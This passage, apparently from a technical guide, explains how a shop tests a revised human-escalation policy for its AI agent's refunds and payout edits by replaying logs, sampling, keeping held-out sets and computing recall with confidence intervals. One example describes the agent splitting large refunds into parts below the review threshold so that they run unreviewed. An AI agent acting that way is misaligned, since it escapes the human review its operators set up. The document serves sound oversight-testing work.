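Within each type, the shop randomly picks which requests to label. Each labeled request has a weight equal to the number of requests of that type in the log divided by the number labeled, so each labeled refund of up to $200 represents 40 such refunds. To estimate how many requests in the whole log have some property, the shop adds up the weights of the labeled requests that have it.

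Leaving out the weights could turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the panel marks as high-value all 400 large refunds, 100 of the edits, and 10 of the labeled refunds between $200 and $1,000, where the goods were never returned. The draft escalates the first two groups and allows the 10 refunds. Without weights, it catches 500 of 510 high-value actions, or 98%, which is above the 95% mark. But the 10 refunds represent 80 in the log, so the draft actually catches about 500 of 580, or 86%.

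*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) made this correction in a study of security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Skills with scripts made up 11.5% of the collection but 40% of the sample, so each received a weight of 0.115/0.40, or about 0.29. In the raw sample, 38.7% of the skills had a vulnerability. Adjusting for both scripts and the site each skill came from lowered the estimate to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan of the full collection had found.

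Sampling this way can also make the estimate more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a model that looks for rare passages about wages in notes from meetings with companies. The researchers divided the passages into ten groups by the model's predicted probability, then simulated drawing 60 from each group 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates fell from 0.034 with simple random sampling to 0.014.

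The gain depends on choosing groups that separate the rare cases from the rest, and the shop's groups don't do this well for refunds with missing returns. Finding 13 of these refunds instead of 10 would raise the estimate for the log from 80 to 104. Since the order record shows whether returned goods have arrived, the shop can put refunds above $200 with outstanding returns in their own group and label every one.

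A policy that keeps a history still needs the whole log, and the sample determines only which verdicts the panel's labels will check.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

An agent that gets no answer from the payment system may send the same refund request three times. If the copies stayed in the log, one mistake would be counted three times. The shop merges requests that have the same order, action and amount and arrive within a few minutes of each other, and it records how many it merged. If two customers each ask for a $25 refund, those are separate requests, so the shop keeps both. The shop's 20,000 requests are those left after merging.

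Duplicates don't always change the score much. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 27% of the 5,000 records were surplus copies, but removing them changed the results by less than one percentage point. The set also contained many versions of the same text in different templates. Counting all versions of a text as one case left at most 1,286 independent cases, so the test provided less evidence than its size suggested.

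Personal data is harder to remove without affecting the test. Williams and colleagues automatically stripped account identifiers and other identifying information from conversations before using them. But if the shop deleted bank account numbers, it would be impossible to distinguish a changed number from an unchanged one when applying the draft. Behnam and colleagues replaced each direct identifier with a consistent substitute. The shop can do the same by using the same made-up number for an account wherever it appears.

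Amounts near a limit must stay exact, because rounding $1,000.01 to $1,000 changes the verdict. A simple check is to run the old policy on the requests before and after the cleaning. A changed verdict suggests that the cleaning removed information the policy needed.

### Writing cases on both sides of each limit

A log may not contain a request for a refund of exactly $1,000, so the shop has to write one. The most useful synthetic requests come in pairs that differ only in one fact that changes the expected verdict.

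| What differs | Should run | Should reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a refund with no return required | $1,000.00 | $1,000.01 |
| Returned goods, for a $900 refund | arrived | required but missing |
| Amount of a refund when the goods are missing | $200.00 | $200.01 |
| Field edited, with a $2,300 payout pending | street name | bank account number |

The draft gets three of these eight requests wrong. It allows the $900 and $200.01 refunds for missing goods, and it escalates the corrected street name. It won't necessarily get three-eighths of the shop's requests wrong, and the shop could raise the score just by adding easy pairs, so the shop should report boundary cases as a list of passes and failures, separate from the rates for the log.

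Harmless cases that look dangerous deserve particular attention if a model gives the verdicts. Beno's set includes commands that only preview a deletion, commands that move a file to the trash, and notes that quote a deletion command. The shop could write a customer message that mentions a stolen bank card but asks only for a $30 refund.

The wording of the dangerous and harmless cases should otherwise be alike. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their detector flagged 21.2% of harmless texts on their own but 3.2% when the same texts were placed in the template used for harmless cases. It flagged 86.0% of malicious texts on their own and 98.0% in templates. If every fraudulent request that the shop invents contains the word "urgent", a model can pass the test by looking for that word. The shop can prevent this by using each customer message twice, once with a harmless request and once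 with a dangerous one.

### Keeping back a held-out set

Anyone who revises the draft after seeing its mistakes will tend to fix those particular mistakes, so the shop needs a held-out set of requests that nobody uses for revision. Before looking at any results, it chooses a cutoff date that leaves the first 60 days for revising the draft and the last 30 for the final test. It samples each part and calculates its weights separately, and checks that the last 30 days include a month-end.

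Splitting the requests by date resembles how the shop will use the policy, since it writes the rules knowing past requests and applies them to later ones. A random split could put two refund requests from the same conversation in different parts, so a fix for the first would also improve the result on the second. If a conversation runs past the cutoff date, all its requests go into the earlier part. The shop also holds back some of its boundary cases.

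Beno, whose requests were synthetic and had no real dates, divided them by scenario. He used the cases from 62 scenarios while developing the system and held out those from 44 others. Before running any model, he sealed the held-out set by recording its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. But after seeing results, he commissioned new rule texts and tested them on the same held-out cases, which he lists as a limitation.

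He then generated 320 cases from 16 new scenarios. The model he chose for his product detected 95.6% of the hazards in these cases, down from 98.2% on the original held-out set, and interrupted 6.7% of the harmless actions, up from 4.8%. Reuse of the old set may explain the difference, but the new scenarios may also have been harder, and the new interruption rate is based on only 60 harmless actions.

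Anthropic used its 52 overeager actions to tune the first stage and to decide which parts of the conversation the classifier should read. Both stages may therefore have higher miss rates on new cases than the ones Anthropic published.

A shop that expects several rounds of revision needs more than one held-out set. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) refined a list of permitted requests step by step and scored each version on a different part of its data. The shop could divide its last 30 days the same way, but they contain only about 130 edits to payout records, so each part would have few. If the draft fails the final test, the shop can add those 30 days to the requests it uses for revision and test the next draft on the following month's requests.

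## Running the replay and comparing verdicts

The shop should run its first replay on an older log, from the 90 days before the 90-day log it has just prepared, because nobody may see results for the last 30 days of the prepared log before the final test. The older log also holds 20,000 requests, but fewer of them are mid-sized refunds or edits to payout records.

### The procedure

For each stored request, the tester restores the facts that a policy could have read at that moment, runs both policies and saves the two verdicts. In outline:

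```
load the old policy and the draft, each at a fixed version
cut both off from the shop's live systems

for each request in the log, oldest first:
    facts = the values a policy could read when the agent made the request
    if a fact that either policy needs is missing:
        add the request to "could not evaluate"
        go on to the next request

    old_verdict, old_rule = evaluate(old policy, request, facts)
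    draft_verdict, draft_rule = evaluate(draft, request, facts)
    save the request, the facts, both verdicts and both rules

    if old_verdict differs from the verdict in the log:
        add the request to "check the facts"
    if old_verdict differs from draft_verdict:
        add the request to "changed"
```

For a $640 refund, the program records that the old policy returned "escalate" under the $200 rule and that the draft returned "allow" with no matching rule. It then adds the request to the list of changes.

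Saving the matching rule for each request helps the tester find broken rules. If somebody misspelled the tool's name in the draft's rule for payout records, the draft would allow every edit, and the tester would see in the results that the rule never matched. A rule with no matches in 90 days may instead cover something rare, and a hand-written test can show whether the rule works.

Comparing the old policy's replayed verdicts with the logged ones tests whether the facts were restored correctly. If the shop used one version of the old policy for the whole 90 days, replaying the requests through it should reproduce every logged verdict. Where a verdict differs, the tester has probably restored a wrong fact or loaded the wrong version, and the draft policy's verdict on that request is equally doubtful.

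*Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a replay function already included in ai-tool-guard, a library that checks agents' tool calls. The function evaluates a recorded list of calls in order and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval" for each, without running a tool or asking anyone for approval. It skips the library's rate limits and its detectors for planted instructions, so it can return "allow" for a call that the live system would stop for one of those reasons. Each recorded call has a tool name, arguments and optional facts about the user. A rule about whether returned goods have arrived would work only if the tester put that fact into one of those fields.

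### Precedents in cloud access control

Administrators already use this method to test access policies, which determine which people and programs may use a company's files, databases and servers. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves access attempts from the last 90 days, evaluates them under both the current policy and the proposed one, and lists the attempts with different results. Evaluating the attempts again under the current policy keeps the list from including differences caused by other edits that administrators made during the 90 days.

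The simulator labels a change as access gained or access revoked. It uses "potentially gained", "potentially revoked" or "unknown" when it lacks the information for a full evaluation, for instance because the policy contains a condition it doesn't support. The shop's "could not evaluate" list serves the same purpose.

The tool suits fairly small logs. A simulation fails if the project or organization has more than 5,000 access logs for the 90 days, and the shop's log is four times that limit. The command-line version replays the most recent 1,000, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, a reference page updated in May 2026. At about 222 requests a day, those would cover only four and a half days and could easily miss the month-end rush of edits to bank details.

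The logs may also be slightly old. For the version that tests deny policies, Google Cloud says that the replayed period usually ends one day before the simulation but can end as many as 10 days before, and that some of the data may be newer than the rest. Ten days is about 2,200 of the shop's requests. This version also uses only each user's most recent attempt to use a given permission on a given resource. It compares the replay with the logged result without re-evaluating the attempt under the current policy, so some of the blocks it reports can come from a deny policy other than the one being tested.

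Uber built a simulator for policy changes. As an example of what can go wrong, the company describes an accidental change that left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. The simulator creates two policy engines on the server where employees edit policies, one with the current rules and one with the proposed rules. It replays 30 or 90 days of logged accesses on both, depending on the kind of access, without deploying either engine. Producing the report takes about 30 seconds. A reviewer can rerun the simulation if other changes have made the report outdated, or test several pending changes together.

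Part of that speed comes from storing less. For detailed accesses, Uber keeps only the actor, the action and the resource, and records each combination once, because an analyst often needs to know only that an access occurred. The shop needs fuller records, because a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund could look identical without their amounts, and a list of distinct combinations doesn't show how many requests would reach a reviewer. Uber's simulator also can't yet handle policies that look up attributes at decision time, such as a rule that depends on a customer's pending payout, because the server it runs on may have no access to those attributes.

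Both companies pay particular attention to people losing access they need. Uber's simulation starts automatically when a change removes a grant, and Google's version for deny policies reports only revoked access. For the shop, it is usually worse if an action that used to wait for a person's approval now runs without it, so the shop's report has to list changes in both directions.

### Replaying Open Policy Agent's decisions

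Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine that evaluates policies written as code. A program sends it a description of a request, and the engine returns a decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what the engine can record about each decision, including the input, result, time and policy version, as well as which rules applied if their author gave them identifiers.

Styra, which makes tools for the engine, uses these logs for replay. Its *Test Policies* describes a function that reruns past decisions with a draft policy, lists those with different results and estimates the share that changed. If a policy calls an outside service, Styra's product by default tries to make that call during a test. Testers can supply prepared answers to get reproducible results, but the product makes the real call if no prepared answer fits.

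The shop's replay should not make real calls to outside services. If a policy looks up a customer's fraud score through such a service, the replay would get today's score, and the service might count the lookup as new activity by the customer. The replay should stop at the call and mark the request as one it could not evaluate.

Styra's *OPA Control Plane Documentation* describes a command that replays past decisions, 100 by default, to check a move from one system to another. The policy should be the same before and after the move, so every difference needs an explanation. Common causes include data sources that nobody copied to the new system and a live policy that differs from the version in the code repository. Styra calls the command temporary because it depends on logs from the older product. The shop can run a similar check by replaying the old policy on 100 requests before it tests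 the draft. It should go on to the draft only if that replay reproduces the logged verdicts.

### What the log has to contain

A log that supports a replay needs these items for each request:

- the tool name and the exact arguments
- every value that the policy read, with the time it read it
- the policy version, and any standing permissions that users had granted
- the verdict and the rule that produced it
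- for a model-based policy, the text the model read, its instructions and its exact version

The log should also include values that the old policy didn't use but a new one might. The shop's old policy used only the refund amount. If its log had stored nothing else, the shop couldn't replay a rule about missing returns.

Even a log that had all this when the engine wrote it can lose some of it later. Open Policy Agent lets users erase or overwrite sensitive fields, and the entry lists which fields they changed. Users can also exclude whole classes of decisions or cap the number logged per second. The engine discards entries above the cap, which come from the busiest moments, so the log understates the peak load that reviewers would find hardest to handle. The engine can also store the answers that a policy received from outside services, but if they make an entry too large to upload, it drops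 them and keeps the rest. A later replay may then lack the fact that determined the verdict.

Fatmi's system removes the agent's explanations and reasoning traces before the policy evaluates an action, so that they can't affect the verdict. Leaving them out also means the replay doesn't have to run the agent again, which could produce a different action. This works well for the shop's rules, but a reviewer model such as OpenAI's Auto-review reads a transcript of the conversation. The shop would have to store that transcript as one of the facts and give the model the stored copy.

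Fatmi's compact decision record contains hashes of the action and the system's state. As with Beno's sealed test set, a hash reveals whether someone has altered the data, but nobody can recover a customer's balance from it. The paper claims that a replay needs only the record, but by its own definition the tester must look up the full action and state for each hash, and keeping full copies is optional. The shop should therefore keep the full action and state.

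The shop also has to capture those values just before the policy gives its first verdict. In Fatmi's design, a reviewer's approval becomes part of the system's state, and the policy then evaluates the request again. If the tester restores the state from after the approval, the old policy returns "allow" for a $640 refund that had waited an hour for a reviewer.

Records of every decision may still be too incomplete to replay. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how often simple checks accept incomplete records, using 64 synthetic cases in eight record formats. Eight cases were complete, and the other 56 had evidence removed or a contradiction introduced. A check that accepted any case with a trace of the decision wrongly accepted 48 of the 64, or 75%. A check for a ledger entry wrongly accepted 32, or 50%. Both accepted all eight cases that lacked the policy information. Two stricter checks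 accepted only the complete cases.

These percentages don't show how often real logs are incomplete, because Solozobov chose the number of defective cases. A check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. The result does show that logging every decision is a poor reason to trust a replay.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, examined existing records from agents and from safety tests of agents. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 on a twelve-field measure of how much of a decision someone could reconstruct. None of the scored traces met the preconditions for replay. The set is small, and the replays Solozobov has in mind would also change what a monitor could see or what the agent was permitted to do, which takes more information than replaying a refund limit. The two papers also share an author and a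 way of scoring records, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the shop should expect its first log to lack something needed for replay.

### A missing balance and a balance from the wrong day

The shop's draft escalates every edit to a payout record, so its verdict doesn't depend on how much money is pending. The owners might consider a narrower rule that escalates a new bank account number only if the pending payout is above $1,000. A customer changed the number three days before the month-end payout, when $2,300 was pending. The shop has since paid out the money.

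| Balance that the replay uses | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $2,300, stored with the request | escalate |
| $0, read from the database today | allow |
| missing, which the program treats as zero | allow |
| missing, which the program treats as a failure | deny |

The rule would have given only the first verdict at the time. The second looks like a missed escalation, and the tester would blame the rule for a mistake caused by the test.

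Such mistakes don't cancel out over a large log. The monthly payout empties the balances, so nearly every past edit looks harmless when the replay reads today's figures. Similarly, a camera that was missing when the agent proposed the refund may have arrived since, and a rule about missing returns would then allow a refund that it should have escalated. The refund also changes the order's record. If the replay reads today's record, a policy against refunding an order twice will refuse the first refund because the record already shows it.

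Fatmi's system denies an action when the policy lacks an input it needs. This is sensible in live use, where the alternative is to let the action run unchecked. In a replay, denials caused by an incomplete log make the policy look stricter than it is, so the procedure lists those requests separately.

The shop should break that list down by type of request. If 60 of the 180 edits in the older log had no stored balance, they would make up only 0.3% of all requests but a third of the edits. The shop could try to rebuild the missing balances by adding up each customer's credits and payouts up to the time of the request. It can test this method on the other 120 edits by comparing the results with their stored balances.

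### When a model gives the verdicts

Fixed rules always give the same verdict for the same request and facts. A language model may not, so the tester has to control more of the conditions and repeat the replay more times.

The tester should first specify an exact model version, and keep the instructions and settings fixed. Some providers offer a model name that always points to their latest release. If the shop uses such a name to replay the old policy in May and the draft in June, it may be comparing two models as well as two policies. If the provider has withdrawn the model that the old policy used, the shop can only compare the draft with the logged verdicts, each of which is a single answer that might have been different on another run.

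The tester should replay the same policy twice before comparing it with another, to measure how much its verdicts vary between runs. Suppose the shop tries a model that reads the customer's message, and on 200 of the 20,000 requests it escalates four times out of five and otherwise allows. Two replays of this policy would disagree on about 64 requests (200 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the shop then compared the old policy with a draft and found 64 changes, it couldn't attribute them to the draft.

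A single run would also miss most of the dangerous requests, because each of the 200 has an 80% chance of coming out as "escalate". With five runs, the tester has a 67% chance of seeing at least one "allow" for a given request, and it takes 14 runs to raise that chance above 95%. Running the whole log 14 times would take 280,000 model calls for each policy. The shop can save money by repeating only the requests that the panel marked as high-value and those whose verdicts changed.

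Taking the majority verdict of several runs would make the policy look better than it is. The live policy, which runs the model once per request, would allow each of these 200 requests 20% of the time, but a majority of five runs would allow it only about 6% of the time. The shop should report how often the policy allowed each high-value request.

In an optional part of Solozobov's benchmark, a model judges the records. Anyone who uses this part must report the model family, the version of the instructions, how much repeated judgments vary, and the share of malformed answers. These are good items for the shop's report too. The replay has to treat malformed answers as the live program does, so if the live program escalates a refund when it can't read the model's answer, the replay should record "escalate".

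### Reading the 1,480 changes

The shop's two policies are fixed rules, so one run of each is enough. On the older log they give these verdicts:

| Old policy | Draft | Requests | Type of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| escalate | escalate | 400 | refunds above $1,000 |
| escalate | allow | 1,300 | refunds above $200, up to $1,000 |
| allow | escalate | 180 | edits to payout records |
| allow | allow | 18,120 | refunds up to $200 |

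The draft changes 1,480 verdicts, or 7.4%. That share depends on the traffic as well as the policies. In the newer log, which has 3,200 mid-sized refunds and 400 edits, the same two policies would disagree on 3,600 requests, or 18%.

Styra suggests that a draft that changes 1% of past decisions is much safer than one that changes 90%. The share is a reasonable way to catch a typing error that affects everything, but a poor measure of how serious the changes are. A draft that only stopped escalating the 400 largest refunds would change 2% of the verdicts, far fewer than the shop's draft, but would be much more dangerous.

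Totals can also mislead. The sample code for ai-tool-guard compares two policies by how many calls each denies, and labels the second "stricter" or "more permissive" accordingly. If the same method were applied to escalations, the shop's draft would be labeled more permissive, because escalations fall from 1,700 to 580. The draft is more permissive overall, but the difference of 1,120 hides the 180 edits that it treats more strictly. Two policies could even escalate the same number of requests without escalating any of the same ones.

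The 1,300 loosened verdicts deserve attention first. If the draft is wrong about one of them, the money goes out without anyone having seen the request, whereas a wrong verdict among the 180 tightened ones only leads to a review and a delay. The log holds a reviewer's decision on each of the 1,300, so the shop can start with the refunds that the reviewer rejected and the draft would have approved. It can then check those where it required a return and the goods hadn't arrived.

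Suppose there are 26 refunds in the first group and 30 in the second. Someone can read all 56 in under six hours, at six minutes each. The shop also draws a random sample from the remaining 1,244, because the reviewers may have approved some of them out of habit.

If the panel labels these requests, the shop should mix in some unchanged ones so that the panelists can't guess the draft's verdicts. The error rates for the whole log exclude the results for the 56 hand-picked refunds.

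No reviewer decided the requests behind the 180 tightened verdicts, so the shop can sort them by the field the agent changed. If 45 replace a bank account number and 135 correct a name or an address, the owners may prefer a rule that escalates only new account numbers. They can write it and run the replay again the same day. The list of changes would then contain 45 tightened verdicts, and the owners could check that it still included every new account number.

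The 18,520 unchanged verdicts can be wrong too, because both policies can make the same mistake. Suppose the agent refunded a $1,400 order in eight parts over two days, each below $200. Both policies allowed all eight, so none appears among the changes, although either policy would have sent a single $1,400 refund to a person. The shop can find such cases only by also reviewing unchanged requests. The panel's sample already includes small refunds, but each should come with a list of earlier refunds on the same order so that panelists can recognize a split refund.

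## Counting the errors and the review work

To count each policy's errors, suppose the panel has labeled all 20,000 requests in the older log and marked 200 of them as high-value. To keep the counts simple, suppose also that every return the shop required had arrived before the refund, and that 64 of the 180 edits to payout records replaced a bank account number. (These assumptions replace the 30 missing returns and 45 new account numbers used above.)

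| | Draft escalates | Draft allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value actions | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Routine actions | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| Total | 580 | 19,420 | 20,000 |

### Recall, needless escalations and workload

Escalation recall is the share of high-value actions that the policy escalates to a person. The needless-escalation rate is the share of routine actions that it escalates. The reviewers' work also depends on how many requests they get each day and how many of those are high-value.

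| | Old policy | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation recall | 136 of 200 (68%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Needless-escalation rate | 1,564 of 19,800 (7.9%) | 396 of 19,800 (2%) |
| Share of escalations that are high-value | 136 of 1,700 (8%) | 184 of 580 (32%) |
| Reviews per day | 18.9 | 6.4 |

The draft does better than the old policy on every line. The old policy's recall is low because it allows all 64 changes of account number. But the draft's recall is still below the 95% minimum that the owners asked for in their note.

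Recall and the needless-escalation rate mean little apart, since escalating everything would give a recall of 100%.

Published error rates may use a different denominator. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) divides both wrongly allowed actions and needless reviews by the total number of cases. By that method, the draft's rate of missed escalations would be 16 in 20,000, or 0.08%, although it misses 8% of the high-value actions. In a test on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, the paper's system wrongly allowed nothing and sent 30 actions to review needlessly, which the paper reports as 20%. Two annotators had agreed that 80 of the 150 actions should run, so the system sent 37.5% of those 80 to review. The numerator can also be wrong. The paper gives the language model Gemma a false-review rate of 2.7%, or four cases in 150, but Gemma should have denied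 three of those four actions, and the paper's formula excludes such cases.

The share of escalations that are high-value depends on how common high-value actions are. In the shop's log, high-value actions make up 1% of requests and 32% of escalations. In a made-up set with equal numbers of high-value and other requests, the same recall and needless-escalation rate would make them 98% of escalations.

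The workload also depends on the mix of requests. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a control system on 43 scripted actions. The version that tied its decisions to the current state of the system sent 14 actions to a person, and the other sent 5. Among the 23 actions that shouldn't have gone through, the first version had 1 harmful effect, compared with 15 for the other. As the paper points out, these rates apply only to the script, so a company that adopted the stricter version couldn't assume it would send a third of its own requests to a person.

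*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage isn't enough to define a workable policy without the expected number of cases people will have to handle. A needless-escalation rate of 2% means 4.4 needless reviews a day at the shop, but 4,400 at a company with a thousand times the traffic.

A daily average can also hide the busiest days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. Suppose 120 of the shop's 180 edits arrive in the three days before each of the three month-end payouts. On those nine days the draft would send reviewers about 18 requests a day, nearly three times the average but still below the limit of 40.

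The shop also can't work out the review load from an agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the agent and reviewers together to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The paper selected answers for review by the agents' stated confidence and assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right.

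### Where the errors fall

The totals don't tell the shop which rule to change, so it breaks them down by type of request.

| | High-value | of which escalated | Routine | of which escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 136 | 120 | 19,684 | 280 |
| Edits to payout records | 64 | 64 | 116 | 116 |

The draft holds every edit, including the routine ones, so its recall for edits is 100%. For refunds, its recall is 88%, and it holds 1.4% of the routine ones. The overall rate of 2% for routine requests doesn't show this difference.

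All 16 missed escalations are parts of refunds that the agent split. For example, it refunded an $1,800 order in two parts of $900, and the draft allowed both because each was below $1,000. The panel counts only the later part as a miss, because nobody could have known at the first $900 that more would follow. When a $2,400 order is refunded in three parts of $800, the second and third parts are both misses, because the running total passes $1,000 at the second. The 16 misses come from six orders refunded in two parts and five refunded in three.

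Of the 396 needless escalations, 280 are refunds for expensive orders that customers canceled before the shop dispatched them. These refunds are above $1,000, but the possible loss isn't, because the shop still has the goods. The other 116 are corrections of names or addresses in payout records.

The shop then rewrites both rules. A refund now needs a person's approval if it would bring the total refunded on a dispatched order above $1,000. An edit needs approval only if it changes the bank account number.

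### Why a rerun on the same log flatters the new rules

On the older log, the revised draft escalates all 200 high-value actions and none of the routine ones, at 2.2 reviews a day. This shows that the shop has written the rules correctly, but it is a poor forecast because the shop designed them around these 412 errors. Next month the agent may split a refund across two orders a customer placed on the same day, or refund an order that has left the warehouse but isn't yet listed as dispatched. The revised draft would allow both refunds.

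When the shop picks the best-scoring of several drafts, that score tends to overstate how good the draft is, even if nobody has tailored a rule to a particular error. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They studied programs that try many prompts on the same test questions and keep the best one. The winning prompt's score partly reflects luck. Suppose the shop tried ten drafts that would each catch 92% of high-value actions in the long run. If their misses were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 95% on 200 cases on average, and the shop might think it had found a draft that passes.

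The held-out set guards against both problems. Chatrath and colleagues also use one. They choose the cheapest review policy that meets the target on 375 cases, then test it unchanged on the other 375. A policy that only just meets the target on the first half tends to fail on the second, so they aim five percentage points above the target when choosing. The shop could likewise require more than 95% on the log it uses for revision.

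*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes several rounds of held-out testing on software that replaces personal details in documents before a company sends them to an outside language model. The developers tested each version once, on a new held-out set, and then used the errors to build the next version. They decided in advance that the seventh set would be the last and that they would publish its result whatever it was. The software didn't pass every threshold. The developers had also changed some scoring rules after seeing data, which weakens the results, but they list those changes and say whether each one raised or lowered the scores.

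Reusing a held-out set doesn't always do much damage. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. It also describes limiting the damage by telling whoever proposes the changes only whether each one passed. If the shop can't collect new requests in time, the person who runs the final test could tell the people who write the rules only whether the draft passed, not which requests it got wrong.

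### How far chance could move the figures

Barring labeling mistakes, the panel's count of 16 misses is exact for those 90 days. But the owners want to know how the policy will perform in the future. If future requests resemble the log, the 200 high-value actions are a sample, and another 200 would produce a somewhat different number of misses.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the long-run rate. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. A common choice for rates is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

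(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 16 misses in 200, the interval runs from about 5% to 13%. The draft's long-run recall could therefore be between 87% and 95%, with the pass mark at the edge of that range. The interval for the needless-escalation rate is much narrower, from 1.8% to 2.2%, because it is based on 19,800 routine actions. Anthropic's test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions had a miss rate of 17%, or about nine misses, and the interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

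Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 cases, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives a range of zero width, which would imply that the policy never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They found that the bootstrap, which estimates the range by repeatedly resampling the test results, also did badly on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases.

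A policy that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If a policy missed 1% of high-value actions, the chance of seeing no miss in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. No miss in 300 cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n cases with no miss, this limit is roughly 3/n. It is nearly 5% for the draft's 64 changes of account number, so "misses no change of account number" is a weaker result than it sounds. The VeriWeave system allowed none of the 70 actions that the annotators wanted reviewed or denied, but its miss rate could still be as high as about 4%.

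With fixed rules, testing more cases of the same kind adds little. If the draft's rule recognizes edits by the tool's name, the shop learns about as much from three edits through that tool as from 300. The rule would miss every account number change the agent makes through a different tool, so the shop learns more by testing a few edits through each available tool.

The owners also have to decide whether the 95% minimum applies to the observed recall or to the lower end of its confidence interval. Chatrath and colleagues use the lower end, which is much stricter, as the table shows for a one-sided limit at 95% confidence.

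| Misses in the test | High-value actions needed to support a recall of 95% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 181 |

With 200 high-value actions, a draft could miss at most four and still pass, an observed recall of 98%. A draft with a long-run recall of 97% is good enough, but it would pass only about 28% of the time. If the shop's 30 held-out days contain only 60 high-value actions, a single miss would fail the draft. The shop can reduce the risk of rejecting a good draft by labeling more high-value actions.

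All these ranges assume that the requests are independent, but the draft's 16 misses come from only 11 orders. Treating misses on the same order as related increases the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, by about a quarter. The effect can be far larger when many trials share a prompt and a game, as in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which reports how language models play strategic games. Allowing for this made the intervals for single models 4.1 times as wide at the median. The shop should group requests by order, or by customer if one person can account for several misses.

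### Checking only some of the allowed requests

The shop could label all 580 escalations and a random tenth (1,942) of the 19,420 requests that the draft allowed, instead of labeling all 20,000. Suppose two requests in the sample are high-value. Each represents ten allowed requests, so the shop would estimate 20 misses and a recall of 184 out of 204, or 90%.

The uncertainty is now much greater. The 95% range for two finds in 1,942 corresponds to between about 2 and 72 misses in the whole log, so recall could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The check can't distinguish a draft that passes easily from one that fails badly. (This range comes from the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider somewhat too wide.)

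A small check can also make a policy look perfect. If the log contains 16 misses, a random tenth has an 18.5% chance of including none of them, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the same problem in legal searches, where a company has to find all the relevant documents among perhaps millions. He notes that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to check fewer of the documents it left out, because they are then less likely to find a relevant one. Reporting a range for recall removes most of that incentive. If the shop checked 1,942 requests and found no misses, it would still have to allow for as many as 37 misses and a recall as low as 83%.

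The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. Checking 100 returned documents and 100 of the 100,000 others gives an average estimate of 31%. To get a range, he recommends calculating the probability of each possible number of relevant documents among those returned and among the rest. He then draws many pairs of numbers using those probabilities, calculates the recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method also works when the shop labels different shares of different types of request. In the newer log, the 10 misses found among 400 labeled mid-sized refunds represented an estimated 80 misses in total. A Wilson interval puts that total between about 44 and 145, and recall between about 77% and 92%, so that sample would be large enough to show that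 the draft fails.

The shop might prefer to use its 1,942 checks where it expects misses. If it labels all 1,300 refunds between $200 and $1,000, it finds all 16 misses. But that leaves only 642 checks for the 18,120 smaller refunds, and even if none of the 642 is high-value, there could be about 104 misses among the smaller refunds. Searching the database for orders with more than $1,000 in total refunds would take less work and find every split refund, whatever the size of its parts. The shop can then use the random checks to look for problems it hasn't thought of.

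Labeling mistakes do more harm in such a check than elsewhere. If a panelist wrongly marks one routine request in 1,000 as high-value, 1,942 checks will produce about two false finds, and the shop will conclude that the draft misses 20 high-value actions when it may miss none. Another panelist should therefore recheck every find.

A language model could label all 19,420 allowed requests, but the shop can't simply count the model's labels. Arawjo found that tests run on a model's raw judgments produce too many false findings, even when the model agrees closely with people. He recommends correcting the judgments with a smaller set of human labels. Suppose the model marks 12 allowed requests as high-value. In the random tenth, it marks one and the panel finds two. The model is one short in that tenth, which suggests it is ten short overall, so the corrected estimate is 22 misses. The uncertainty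 in this correction depends on how often the model and the panel disagree.

### Weighing errors by their cost

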